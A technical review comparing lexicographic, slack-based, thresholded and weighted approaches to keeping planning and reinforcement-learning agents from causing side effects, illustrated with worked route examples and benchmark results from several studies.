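The multi-step version of the theorem applies only to agents that discount the future heavily. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The margin for low impact is at most α₄, and M is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9. With such a discount factor, a cost two steps ahead gets less than 1.3% of the weight of an immediate one. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as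 γ approaches 1, but this can't satisfy the requirement because larger weights also increase M. The theorem as stated does not cover, for example, a robot that plans a route with γ = 0.95.

### Orders that depend on the situation

A robot may meet both kinds of harm on one trip, so a single order of objectives may not suit the whole trip. Rustagi and colleagues let the order change with the context. In one of their simulations, an underwater robot collects a chemical sample and takes it to a drop-off point. Its normal order is delivery first, then avoiding damage to coral, then saving battery. Avoiding damage comes first when the robot carries a sample near coral, and saving battery comes first in eddy currents. Where contexts overlap, the coral context takes precedence.

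The other two simulations involve a warehouse robot and a taxi. The table shows how often each method reached the goal. The conflict check detects and repairs policies that send the agent round in circles.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lexicographic MDP, adapted to contexts | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| Contextual orders, no conflict check | 88.4% | 83.0% | 95.2% |
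| Contextual orders with conflict check | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with contexts learned from an expert | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

The method thus works well if the designer can say which context applies in each state. In the last row, the agent has to infer this from ten expert runs. Its policies had no conflicts, but in the taxi problem it often assigned the wrong context and failed to arrive in more than a third of runs.

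Contextual orders have no slack in this model, so the order within each context is strict. Near coral, the robot accepts any delay to prevent the slightest damage, and elsewhere it accepts damage it might cause later to avoid the slightest delay. The order can also change too late. If the fastest path leads into a narrow passage through the coral, the robot enters it under the task-first policy and, under the coral-first policy, can then only take the least harmful way out. Rustagi and colleagues also point out that deciding which objective comes first in each context is an ethical question, which experts often answer subjectively.

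When the model represents severe and mild harm separately, a designer can instead use one order with three levels: severe harm first with no slack, then the task with some slack, then mild harm. Suppose that route A could injure someone and the other routes could not. The first level excludes A, so the fastest remaining route is B, which takes 12 units of time. A slack of 4 then allows routes of up to 16 units, and the robot takes D. Since the planner measures the slack from the fastest safe route, a dangerous shortcut no longer reduces the time available for avoiding mild harm. But if every route could injure someone, this order would still send the robot along the least dangerous one. To make the robot stay where it is in that case, the designer has to add a fixed cap on severe harm.

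## Comparison with weighted penalties

Slack and harm caps both keep the two objectives apart. A *weighted penalty* adds them together, so that the planner

minimizes V₁(π) + w × V₂(π)

over all policies. The weight w is the amount of task cost that the designer would accept to avoid one point of penalty. This is an ordinary MDP in which each step costs C₁ + wC₂, so a standard solver can handle it in one solve, and no limit can leave it without a solution. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that multiplying every reward by the same positive factor doesn't change which policies are optimal. Only the ratio between the objectives matters, and dividing by w gives the sum that the CARL algorithm uses, V₂ + λV₁ with λ = 1/w.

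Miura and colleagues consider weights suitable when the designer knows the exact trade-off in advance. They warn that otherwise the right weight is hard to specify, and a wrong one can make the agent behave unexpectedly.

### Which routes a weight can select

The weighted costs of the four routes are 10 + 20w for A, 12 + 5w for B, 14 + 4w for C and 16 for D.

| Weight w | A | B | C | D | Chosen route |
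|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 16 | A |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14.5 | 16 | 16 | B |
| 0.8 | 26 | 16 | 17.2 | 16 | B or D |
| 1 | 30 | 17 | 18 | 16 | D |
| 3 | 70 | 27 | 26 | 16 | D |

A and B tie when 10 + 20w = 12 + 5w, which gives w = 2/15, or about 0.13. B and D tie at w = 0.8. The planner therefore chooses A when w is below 2/15, B between 2/15 and 0.8, and D above 0.8.

The weighted-penalty planner never chooses C, because C beats B only if the weight w is above 2 and beats D only if w is below 0.5. A planner with a slack of 4 picks C if it must pick a single route. A policy is *supported* if some weight makes it optimal. C is *unsupported* because an equal mixture of B and D takes the same time and has a lower penalty, 2.5, although no other single route is better than C in one objective without being worse in the other. If C had a penalty of 2, the weighted-penalty planner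 would choose it for any weight between 2/3 and 1.

Someone who values every point of penalty at the same amount of time loses nothing here, because B or D always suits them better than C. C is the right choice for someone who has at most 14 units of time and won't let the robot choose at random.

### What the 2015 proof establishes

Wray and colleagues prove that weighting the objectives can miss the optimal policy of a lexicographic MDP. Their example has four states in two pairs, and in every state the agent can stay or move to the other state of the pair. The first objective has priority in one state of each pair and the second has priority in the other, with no slack. Under LVI, the agent always stays where it is.

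A weighted planner usually prefers one state of a pair, so it stays there and leaves the other. In one pair, staying in both states is optimal only if the second objective counts exactly twice as much as the first, and then only because of a tie. In the other pair, the second objective has to count exactly half as much as the first, so no single weight satisfies both conditions.

The conflict depends on the opposite rankings. An agent that stays everywhere is pursuing one objective in half the states and the other in the rest. Side-effect planning puts the task first in every state, so the proof doesn't show that weights fail there. The proof does apply to models whose ranking changes between states, such as the semi-autonomous car with its tired driver. It also suggests that one weight may not be able to reproduce the contextual orders of Rustagi and colleagues.

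Even for such models, the proof excludes only a fixed weighting of the original rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some single reward function. For the four states, a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for leaving would be enough. A similar reward could make route C optimal. But a designer can write such a reward only after finding the policy some other way.

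### The weight behind each slack

With one ranking and randomized policies, every slack corresponds to at least one weight. The argument uses the occupation measures of the linear program. A mixture of two policies' measures is the measure of another policy, and both costs are linear in it. The set of achievable pairs (V₁, V₂) is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. From here the argument takes three steps:

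1. Let π* be an optimal policy for a slack of δ. Its pair of costs lies on the lower edge of the set.
2. Because the set is convex, a straight line through that point has the whole set on or above it. If the line has slope −λ, then V₂(π) + λV₁(π) ≥ V₂(π*) + λV₁(π*) for every policy π.
3. If λ is positive, dividing by it shows that π* also minimizes V₁ + wV₂ for w = 1/λ.

The same result follows from the *Lagrangian*, which replaces the limit on task cost with a charge of λ for each unit above it:

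L(π, λ) = V₂(π) + λ(V₁(π) − V₁* − δ).

Since λ(V₁* + δ) is the same for every policy, minimizing L means minimizing V₂ + λV₁. The right λ is the optimal dual variable, 1.25 at δ = 4, so w is 1/1.25 = 0.8 units of time per point. The exchange rate between time and penalty is therefore explicit in a weight but only implicit in a slack. If λ is 0, more slack would not lower the penalty, and in a finite model any large enough weight gives a policy with the same penalty.

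| Slack δ | Best policy | Weights that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 to 2/15 |
| between 0 and 2 | a mixture of A and B | 2/15 |
| 2 | B | 2/15 to 0.8 |
| between 2 and 6 | a mixture of B and D | 0.8 |
| 6 or more | D | 0.8 and above |

Conversely, a policy that is optimal for a positive weight is also optimal when the slack equals its loss on the task. If another policy had a lower penalty and no greater loss, its weighted sum of loss and penalty would be lower.

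In the table, a weight of w = 0.8 doesn't determine a single policy, because B, D and all their mixtures have a weighted cost of 16. A standard solver returns either B, which uses only half of a slack of 4, or D, which exceeds it. To find the equal mixture, the planner needs to be given the limit. Miura and colleagues write that weighted methods looking for deterministic policies can't find the optimum. This is true of the solvers, but the right mixture is among the optimal policies for the weighted objective, and CARL makes use of this.

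A designer who adjusts only the weight therefore sees the robot's behavior change in jumps. Raising w from 0.79 to 0.81 moves the robot from B to D and adds 4 units of time, and no weight reliably produces anything in between. Weights also have the same problem as LVI with the ten identical doorways, where each detour adds 2 units of time and saves 15 points. The robot takes no detours when w is below 2/15 and all ten when it is above. A slack of 6 allows three detours, but three is optimal only when w is exactly 2/15, where every other number of detours is equally good.

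### Ranking all policies

A weight that picks the correct best policy may still rank the others wrongly. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking of all policies by several objectives only if a weighted sum of those objectives also reproduces it. So no weight reproduces the strict lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases such as when the two objectives always agree. The same is true of a rule that first requires one objective to reach a threshold and then optimizes another, which is how slack ranks policies once the planner knows V₁*.

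With a slack of 4, the four routes rank C, B, A, D from best to worst, with D last because it exceeds the limit. No single weight can reproduce this ranking, because the weight would have to be above 2 to put C ahead of B and below 0.3 to put A ahead of D.

Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because a program rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. That concern is weaker for an exact planner on a small map, which needs only the best policy.

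### Reproducing the strict order with a small weight

With one ranking, no slack and a finite model, a small enough positive weight w on the penalty selects the same policies as the strict order. Because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, the task cost of every slower policy exceeds V₁* by at least some g > 0. Let H be the largest difference in penalty between any two policies. Compared with a fastest policy, a slower one has a task cost at least g higher and a weighted penalty at most wH lower. If wH is less than g, the planner therefore uses the penalty only to choose among the fastest policies.

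For the four routes, g = 2 and H = 20, so any positive weight below 0.1 is safe. The exact threshold is 2/15, because the route that is 2 units slower saves 15 points rather than 20.

In larger problems, the safe weight can be too small to use. At γ = 0.95 and a cost of 1 per step, paths of 200 and 201 steps differ in discounted cost by only about 0.000035. With H = 20, w would have to be below about 0.0000018. A solver that stops when its values are within 0.01 of the true ones can't reliably account for a penalty that small. Solving the objectives in turn avoids tiny weights, but the planner still needs a rule for when two task costs count as equal.

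If the robot can vary its path continuously, there may be no safe weight. Suppose that moving the path sideways by x adds x² units of time and removes x points of penalty. Under the strict order, the robot stays at x = 0 because every other path is slower. With a weight of w on the penalty, the weighted sum is lowest at x = w/2, so any positive weight makes the robot deviate. With a slack of δ, the robot moves by √δ, as it would with a weight of 2√δ. In this example, each positive slack corresponds to exactly one weight until the penalty reaches zero.

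*Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives an example of this difference when safety is ranked first. An agent must reach a target near an unsafe region, and its risk is the share of its path inside that region. With the strict order, the agent goes around the region, while with a weighted sum it takes a shorter path that passes partly through it.

### Using one weight on two maps

With a weight of 1, the robot takes D on the original map and loses 6 units of time. Suppose it then moves to a house with only two routes: A, with a task cost of 10 and a penalty of 20, and D, with a task cost of 29 and no penalty. The weighted costs are 30 and 29, so the robot takes D and loses 19 units. This loss exceeds a slack of 6, so under that slack a planner limited to single routes takes A. A planner that can randomize takes D with probability 6/19, which reduces the expected penalty from 20 to about 13.7.

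Saisubramanian and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for preferring a lexicographic order: weighted methods need careful tuning and may offer no guarantee about the task. They do offer a guarantee of a kind. Let π be the weighted optimum and π₁ a policy with the lowest task cost. The weighted cost of π can't exceed that of π₁, so

V₁(π) − V₁* ≤ w × (V₂(π₁) − V₂(π)).

The loss on the task is at most w times the penalty avoided. With w = 1, this allows a delay of up to 20 units on either map, and up to 200 in a house where the fastest route does 200 points of harm. Unlike a fixed slack, this limit also depends on what the robot has learned. If the robot mistakenly predicts a penalty of 200 for A, it may accept a delay of up to 200 units to avoid 20 points of real harm.

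In Anand and colleagues' adaptive-querying experiments, the same weight of 1 raised the task cost by 12% to 51%, depending on the problem, even with perfect knowledge of the harm.

Weights can also make an agent abandon its task. Suppose route D is closed, every step costs 1, and the task costs are discounted totals with γ = 0.95. Waiting forever then costs 20 and does no harm. At any weight above 1.6, waiting has a lower weighted cost than A, B or C, so the robot never delivers the box. A slack of 6 excludes waiting, although a slack of 10 would allow it. Without discounting, no weight would give waiting the lowest weighted cost.

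The second robot's longer delay is a reasonable result of using weights, because it has no quicker way to avoid serious harm, and a user who really values a point of penalty at one unit of time would want it to accept the delay. Slack allows the same delay however bad the harm is. With a slack of 6, the robot makes a 6-minute detour to save a doormat worth 2 points, but refuses a 7-minute detour that would save a carpet worth 2,000. With a weight of 1, it skips the first detour and makes the second, which most owners would probably prefer.

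This reply assumes that a given penalty stands for the same amount of damage in every house. If one family's scores are ten times as high as another's for the same damage, the weight has to be ten times smaller. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a related difficulty, that the task and the harm may be measured in different units, such as minutes and the cost of cleaning a rug. Using a weight to convert between them requires someone to know the conversion rate.

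A designer can combine the two methods by minimizing V₁ + wV₂ subject to V₁ ≤ V₁* + δ. The weight determines whether a detour is worthwhile, and the slack limits the total delay. With w = 0.5 and δ = 4, the robot takes B and leaves 2 units of slack unused, because going from B to C would add 2 units of time and save 1 point. On the second map, a slack of 6 would rule out always taking D, even with w = 1. This only requires changing the objective in the linear program's second solve. The drawback is that the user has to supply both w and δ.

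### An experiment with a weighted baseline

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared their lexicographic planner with a weighted method based on *relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues published in 2019. The original method uses the states that remain reachable to measure how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline state. It then multiplies that deviation by a weight β and subtracts the result from the task reward. It doesn't use information about which changes people mind, so it may also penalise harmless or even welcome ones.

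The original method makes assumptions that don't hold for an agent that doesn't initially know its side effects, so Saisubramanian and colleagues calculated the deviation from a learned model of the harm instead. They trained this model on random queries, the least biased form of feedback, and compared each action with doing nothing in the same state. They tried values of β from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training.

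In the box-pushing and driving problems, the weighted agent performed poorly with the learned model, however many queries it was allowed. With a perfect model it did much better, and sometimes came close to the agent that knew the true penalties from the start. Saisubramanian and colleagues say a perfect model is hard to obtain in practice. But their lexicographic planner did well with the same kind of queries.

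These results are stronger evidence against this baseline than against weights in general. If the deviation has the same scale as the penalties, β = 0.8 makes a mild splash worth 4 units of time and a severe one worth 8. Slowing down over a puddle adds only 1 unit, so a weighted planner with roughly correct penalties should slow down every time. The driving model had at most eight combinations of features to learn, and 7,000 random queries should be more than enough for that. The baseline's poor results therefore seem more likely to come from the modified deviation measure, or from how it handles small errors in the learned model, than from the weight itself.

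Saisubramanian and colleagues also used a narrow range of weights, keeping β below 1 because the task had priority. But whether a weight below 1 favours the task depends on the units used to measure the task and the side effects. In the example with four routes, the planner already chooses the harmless route at a weight of 0.9.

The plots for this comparison show only the harm, not the time each agent spent avoiding it. A fairer test would give both planners the same learned penalties, adjust the weight until their average task costs were equal, and then compare the harm. By the Lagrangian argument, exact planners using randomized policies should then cause equal harm, as long as the weighted planner can mix tied policies. Any remaining difference would come from the solvers or from restricting the planners to deterministic policies.

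### Side effects as action costs in symbolic planning

In *symbolic planning*, a state is a list of facts, each action adds or deletes facts, and a plan is a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The goal is a hard requirement, so a plan must reach it however large the penalty. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues turn side effects into action costs, which lets an existing cost-minimizing planner avoid them.

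In the simplest version, a side effect is any change to a fact outside the goal. Once the plan has reached the goal, a special action marks its end. The planner must then check off every fact outside the goal, with a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed. Unchanged facts and the original actions add no penalty, so a plan with the lowest total penalty reaches the goal and changes the fewest other facts.

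Not every change matters, and a small change may matter a great deal to someone else, so two further versions penalize effects on other agents. One adds a penalty for each goal that another agent could have reached before but no longer can, and the other for each existing plan that no longer works. The designer can weight each goal or plan separately. If a goal's weight is the probability that the next agent will want it, the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one least likely to get in that agent's way. Such weights have a clearer meaning than "points per soiled cell".

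In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals can't cross the oil. The direct route stops a beaver and a raccoon from reaching any of their three possible goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that uses this ability well leaves only one goal out of reach.

Klassen and colleagues tested 12 problems, three of which differed only in the number of irrelevant objects. Ordinary plans blocked at least one goal of another agent in five of the 12. When blocked goals were penalized, only the plan for the truck problem still blocked one. Planning with this penalty took 14 to 97 seconds, compared with about half a second without it, not counting the time to translate the problem. Penalizing changed facts protected other agents' goals less reliably. In one floor-painting problem, the resulting plan changed 2 facts instead of 6 but blocked a goal that the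 ordinary plan had left achievable.

Because the original actions have zero cost, these plans can be arbitrarily long. On the four routes, such a planner would take D even if D took 160 units of time. The hard goal guarantees that the robot finishes, as a slack does in an undiscounted problem, but it doesn't limit the delay. Klassen and colleagues leave action costs to future work. Adding costs for the original actions would produce a weighted penalty with a hard goal, as in Pozanco and colleagues' planner.

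A designer could also use such costs to put the task strictly first. If every original action costs 1 and at most 50 facts can change, a penalty of 0.01 per changed fact adds at most 0.5 to the cost of any plan. That is less than the cost of one extra action, so the planner finds one of the shortest plans that changes the fewest facts among them. To allow slack, the designer would have to go back to penalizing only side effects and add a limit on the number of actions.

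## Reinforcement learning with lexicographic objectives

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can calculate the task cost of every action before the agent moves. A reinforcement-learning agent without this model has to estimate these costs from the results of its actions. Errors in the estimates can affect both how well it does the task and which actions it may consider for reducing side effects.

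*Q-learning*, the standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total cost of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. When a step costs c and leads to state s′, the agent updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(c + γ min Q(s′, a′)).

The minimum is taken over the actions a′ in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one new experience changes the estimate. With two objectives, the agent keeps Q₁ for the task and Q₂ for the side-effect penalty. As in LVI, it considers only actions whose Q₁ is within a local slack η of the best, and chooses among them by Q₂.

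### When estimates admit or exclude the wrong actions

Suppose the robot learns the travel times of the four routes with η = 2, which should permit B. If it estimates 10 for A and 12.1 for B, it excludes B and takes A, so an error of 0.1 units of time adds 15 points of penalty. With η = 4, if it estimated 13.9 for D, it would wrongly admit D and lose 6 units of time instead of at most 4.

More experience usually shrinks such errors, but an action near the limit may enter and leave the permitted set many times before that happens. Each change also disturbs what the agent learns about side effects, because the update of Q₂ takes its minimum only over the actions permitted in the next state.

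The strict order is especially sensitive to estimation errors. On the open grid with 35 shortest paths, going east and going north have the same task cost, but the agent may estimate them as 7.00 and 7.01. With η = 0, it rejects going north because of this noise, even if going east leads over the rug. A learning agent therefore needs a positive η even to follow the strict order. Skalse and colleagues warn that if η shrinks towards zero faster than the errors do, the agent may keep excluding equally good actions forever.

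### What lexicographic Q-learning guarantees

In their algorithm, the agent sometimes takes a random action, with a probability that falls over time. Otherwise it goes through the objectives in order, each time keeping the actions within η of the best, and picks at random from those that remain. They prove that it converges to an optimal policy for the strict order under these conditions:

1. The numbers of states and actions are finite, and the costs are bounded.
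2. Either there is discounting, or every policy is certain to reach an end state.
3. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning rates fall neither too fast nor too slowly.
4. η is positive but smaller than the difference in value between any two actions in the same state, on every objective.

Read literally, the fourth condition fails whenever two actions tie, which is the only case where a strict order uses the second objective. The proof still works if η only has to be below the smallest nonzero difference. For the four routes, that difference is 1, between the penalties of B and C, so the theorem covers only the choice of A. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the agent generally can't know the upper limit on η in advance.

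For larger values of η they prove a weaker result. If the first three conditions hold, the loss on the task is eventually at most η/(1 − γ), the same bound as for LVI, and the penalty is eventually at most η/(1 − γ) above that of the strict order's optimal policy. The penalty bound gives little information about the benefit of slack, because it isn't relative to the lowest penalty that the slack allows. The result also gives no bound for a third objective and doesn't ensure that the policy ever stops changing.

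### Thresholds instead of slack

Slack is measured from the optimum, and a learning agent doesn't know the optimum until late in its training. A *threshold* is a fixed level that counts as good enough. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) contrasts a traveller who accepts a trip 20% slower than the fastest possible, which is a slack, with one who needs to arrive within 30 minutes, which is a threshold.

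A threshold resembles a time budget, but it still ranks policies when none of them meets it. If roadworks add 7 units to each of the four routes, a robot with a threshold of 16 takes A, because side effects count only once a route meets the threshold.

*Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning* (TLQ), which Gábor and colleagues introduced in 1998, replaces every task estimate Q₁ above the threshold b with b, giving min(b, Q₁). All good-enough actions then tie, and the agent chooses among them by Q₂. Li and Czarnecki later adapted the method to neural networks for urban driving. According to Tercan and Prabhu, Li and Czarnecki found that clipping the estimates introduced extra bias, and they replaced the threshold with a slack in each state.

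### Known failures of thresholded Q-learning

TLQ ignores penalties that the agent has already received. With a threshold of 16 minutes, a robot that has been travelling for 10 minutes still accepts any action that leaves up to 16 minutes to go, so the trip may take 26 minutes. Tercan and Prabhu credit Vamplew and colleagues with showing in 2011 that TLQ fails when penalties for the thresholded objective accumulate along the way. Travel time accumulates like this, so TLQ is poorly suited to a robot that should avoid side effects within a time limit.

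Tercan and Prabhu add a second failure, in which the agent never reaches its goal. In their maze, the direct path takes two steps and crosses a harmful cell, while the detour around it takes four. If each step has a reward of −1, the detour has a loss of 2, so η must be at least 2 to permit it. In the last cell of the detour, the agent can either step to the goal or bump into the outer wall, which leaves it where it is and has a loss of 1. The same η permits both actions. Since neither does any harm, Q₂ does not favor the goal, and the agent may bump into the wall forever.

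Q₁ is calculated as if the agent will go straight to the goal after one wasted step. This is wrong, as it was for the LVI robot that goes back and forth on a bare floor. Tercan and Prabhu's main version of the maze gives a discounted reward only at the goal. In that version, a uniform slack can permit the detour and forbid the wasted step only if γ is less than about 0.62, well below the usual 0.95 or 0.99.

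An absolute threshold doesn't solve the problem. If it equals the full reward at the goal and later rewards are discounted, only the final step meets the threshold, so the agent ignores the harmful cell on the way. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold, so the agent has no reason to finish.

The third failure concerns when the agent makes detours. Tercan and Prabhu describe a longer maze with severe obstacles near the start and the goal and mild ones in between. Avoiding each obstacle takes two extra steps. A sensible agent might go around the severe obstacles and cross the mild ones. But a threshold loose enough to allow the first detour is even easier to meet closer to the goal, so the agent avoids the mild obstacles too. With slack and discounting, the last detour causes the largest loss, so a slack that permits it also permits all the earlier ones.

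TLQ has worked in published tests where the second objective, such as minimizing the number of steps, gives the agent an incentive to finish. A side-effect penalty gives no such incentive, because the agent can avoid the penalty by standing still.

### Attempts to repair it

Tercan and Prabhu first tried replacing the minimum in the update with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, so that the estimate would include repeated wasted steps. This made the policy oscillate constantly. Next they gave the second objective a threshold too and used the task objective to choose among the actions that passed both thresholds. This removed some pointless losses, but success depended heavily on the two settings, and the problem with early and late detours remained.

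A third version updates Q₁ with the action that the agent would choose under the second objective. In the maze, the estimated loss from bumping into the wall then grows until η rules that action out. After that, the updates are based on the agent going to the goal next time, so the estimated loss falls and the action becomes acceptable again. A buffer around the limit can keep these swings from changing the agent's behaviour, but the final policy then depends on the initial estimates.

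Their more reliable solution adds the remaining budget to the state, as Castellano and colleagues did for limits on damage. Their example is a driver whose employer reimburses tolls up to a fixed amount. The driver receives a reward for a pleasant destination if the trip stays within the budget, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the overspending. Ordinary Q-learning can solve this problem because the problem has only one objective. However, the proof compares individual trips, not averages. If tolls are random, the driver may still accept a small risk of overspending for a much more pleasant destination. A robot that had already learned V₁* could use V₁* + δ as its budget, but it would have to learn separate values for every amount of time left.

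### Policy gradients with a Lagrangian

*Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust the parameters θ of the policy, which is a function, usually a neural network. The agent estimates from its runs how a small change in θ would affect each objective, then changes θ in a direction that improves the objectives. Each objective is a total from the start state, so one limit can cover the whole task without being divided among states.

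Skalse and colleagues use the Lagrangian for this. In terms of costs, once the agent has learned the task and reached a cost of v₁, it minimizes

V₂(θ) + λ(V₁(θ) − v₁ − κ),

where κ is a small tolerance. The weight λ rises while the task cost exceeds v₁ + κ and falls otherwise, but never below 0. The agent doesn't have to finish one stage before starting the next. It learns both objectives together but takes much smaller steps for the lower one, so that the task settles first.

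They prove that this method has the same convergence properties as the single-objective algorithm it builds on. With *advantage actor-critic* (A2C), it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. With *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which discourages large changes to the policy in one update, it approaches a global optimum as the width of the neural networks approaches infinity, under further technical conditions.

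In the proof, κ shrinks to zero, which gives the strict order. Keeping κ at δ would turn the method into slack planning, but the limit on task cost would depend on v₁ instead of the true optimum. If the robot has only discovered route C, v₁ is 14, and a slack of 4 permits a task cost of 18, which is 8 above the true optimum of 10.

### The 2022 benchmarks

Skalse and colleagues found that learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives on random problems with 256 or 512 states. They then compared their algorithms with three methods for constrained reinforcement learning, running each ten times per environment. The lexicographic agents minimized a safety cost first and maximized reward second, whereas an agent limiting mild side effects would put the task first.

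In a pole-balancing problem with a safe region for the cart, lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network earned the most reward of the safer methods. The two lexicographic policy-gradient methods reduced unsafe behavior more aggressively but earned less reward. In a grid with unsafe squares and random slips, the Q-learning method was the safest but earned no reward. The policy-gradient methods earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained methods.

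The third problem was driving through a busy intersection, where every method had about as many collisions as a random driver. Some methods still learned to reach their destination more often, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. That description fits ranked household tasks better than driving, because a car's owner would presumably want the car to stop if it couldn't learn to avoid collisions.

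### Projecting the gradients

Another way to protect the higher objective is to remove the part of each update that would worsen it. Tercan and Prabhu's *lexicographic projection algorithm* (LPA) finds the most important objective that hasn't reached its threshold and computes the direction that improves it fastest. It then turns this direction just far enough to avoid worsening the more important objectives. An optional rule ignores any of these objectives that is better than its threshold, so the agent can give up the surplus.

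A step at right angles to the task's gradient can still raise the task's cost. On the side of a bowl, a straight step along a contour line ends slightly higher up, because the contour curves away. LPA therefore lets the designer require a direction that points slightly downhill for every higher-priority objective. Tercan and Prabhu prove that sufficiently small steps then improve the current objective without worsening the higher-priority ones, if every objective, expressed as a cost, is smooth and bowl-shaped. The task cost of a neural-network policy generally isn't bowl-shaped in the policy's parameters.

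In one maze, the agent's first priority was avoiding harmful cells and its second was saving time, and 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. In another, the first priority was reaching the goal and the second was avoiding harmful cells, as in side-effect planning, and only 4 of 10 runs met that standard. TLQ fails in both mazes, but 4 in 10 is still a low success rate for a small maze. On a third problem, with six objectives, LPA found the right solution only with a suitable safety angle, and TLQ didn't find it.

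Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, use projection without thresholds. Let gᵢ be the direction in which objective i improves fastest. With M objectives, each update takes four steps:

1. Estimate g₁ to g_M from recent runs.
2. Pick a number N from 1 to M at random and consider only the N most important objectives.
3. Find the direction d closest to g_N for which gᵢ · d ≥ 0 for each of these objectives. If only d = 0 qualifies, reduce N by 1 and repeat.
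4. Move the parameters a small distance along d.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the direction that improves the task is g₁ = (1, 0), while the direction that reduces the side-effect penalty is g₂ = (−1, 1). Following g₂ would make the task worse. The closest permitted direction is (0, 1), which reduces the penalty and, for a very small step, leaves task performance unchanged. If g₂ were (−1, 0), no permitted direction would reduce the penalty, so the agent would work on the task alone.

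The random choice in step 2, which Qiu and colleagues call *subproblem exploration*, ensures that the agent trains on every objective. Without it, the agent could spend its early training near the goal of the lowest-priority objective and learn little about the situations that matter for the others.

Their convergence theorem limits the step size to 2gᵢ · d/(Lᵢ‖d‖²) for every objective i, where Lᵢ measures how sharply that objective curves. In the example with g₂ = (−1, 1), g₁ · d is 0, so the largest allowed step size is zero. LPA's safety angle avoids this but adds another setting to tune.

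Qiu and colleagues tested the method in a two-dimensional navigation problem. The objectives were to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and then reach one or two goals in order. The table gives averages over ten runs of a million training steps. Lower collision costs and higher goal scores are better.

| Method | One goal: collision cost | One goal: score | Two goals: collision cost | Score for first goal | Score for second goal |
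|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 19 | 714 | 0 | 631 | 246 |
| Lexicographic PPO | 20 | 740 | 10 | 753 | 382 |
| LPPG without subproblem exploration | 12 | 704 | 0 | 199 | 604 |
| LPPG | 0 | 427 | 0 | 587 | 459 |

Only the full method, LPPG, completed every objective. Its lower score in the problem with one goal reflects the order of the objectives, because the other methods reached the goal by crossing the obstacle. With two goals, its advantage over LPA is less clear. LPA also avoided the obstacle and scored slightly higher on staying on the map and reaching the first goal. A strict order would therefore rank LPA's average result above LPPG's, but these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

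The projection itself is fast when there are few objectives. With one objective, it took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18.3 milliseconds for the fastest general-purpose solver. This advantage had almost disappeared at 50 objectives.

In a second test, a simulated humanoid had to stay upright, move forward and save energy, in that order of priority. Compared with PPO using the standard weights, LPPG raised the forward score from 62 to 108 and reduced energy use from 27 to 16. The score for staying upright fell from 571 to 543, though scores varied by more than that across the five runs. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random choice of subproblems, which leaves less training for the first objective.

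The permitted worsening was zero in all these tests. The method allows a positive value εᵢ, by requiring gᵢ · d ≥ −εᵢ, but this slack applies to each update separately. If each update may add 0.01 to the task cost, a thousand updates may add 10. To enforce a total slack of δ, the agent would also have to keep comparing its current task cost with the best it has found.

### Side effects among cooperating robots

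*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) applies lexicographic Q-learning with a positive slack to side effects. Its robots push boxes in separate rooms. A single robot pushing across a noisy floor does no harm, but there is a penalty of 10 when robots in adjacent rooms do so at the same time. Each robot learns its own task and removes the actions whose loss on that task exceeds its local slack. Neighbours then choose jointly from their remaining actions to minimize the shared penalty.

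With six robots, this removed about 60% of the side effects, while the average task value stayed within 90% of the original. Robots that learned separately, each given an equal share of the joint penalty, removed about 50% and lost more task value. The best result was a 90% reduction with seven robots.

Choudhury and colleagues set the slack to 100% in the tests with different team sizes, but teams of four to six robots used between 3% and 7% of it on average, and the team of seven used 36%. The conversion to local slack probably explains much of this low use, since at γ = 0.95 it allows only a twentieth of the total at each choice. The feedback was simulated and free of errors, so the tests give little evidence of how the robots would learn from real people.

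### Agents built on language models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of slack-bounded side-effect avoidance on agents built on language models. Policy gradients are the more natural starting point because developers already train language models with PPO and related methods. A test would need a measurable task cost, such as the number of tool calls, and a penalty for harm such as deleting unrelated files. It would also need a reliable estimate of the lowest task cost, because slack is measured from that minimum. Projection would be harder to use because of the memory it needs. Qiu and colleagues used networks with three hidden layers of 64 units, for which an extra gradient takes almost no memory. For a language model with billions of parameters, each objective's gradient can take as much memory as the model itself.
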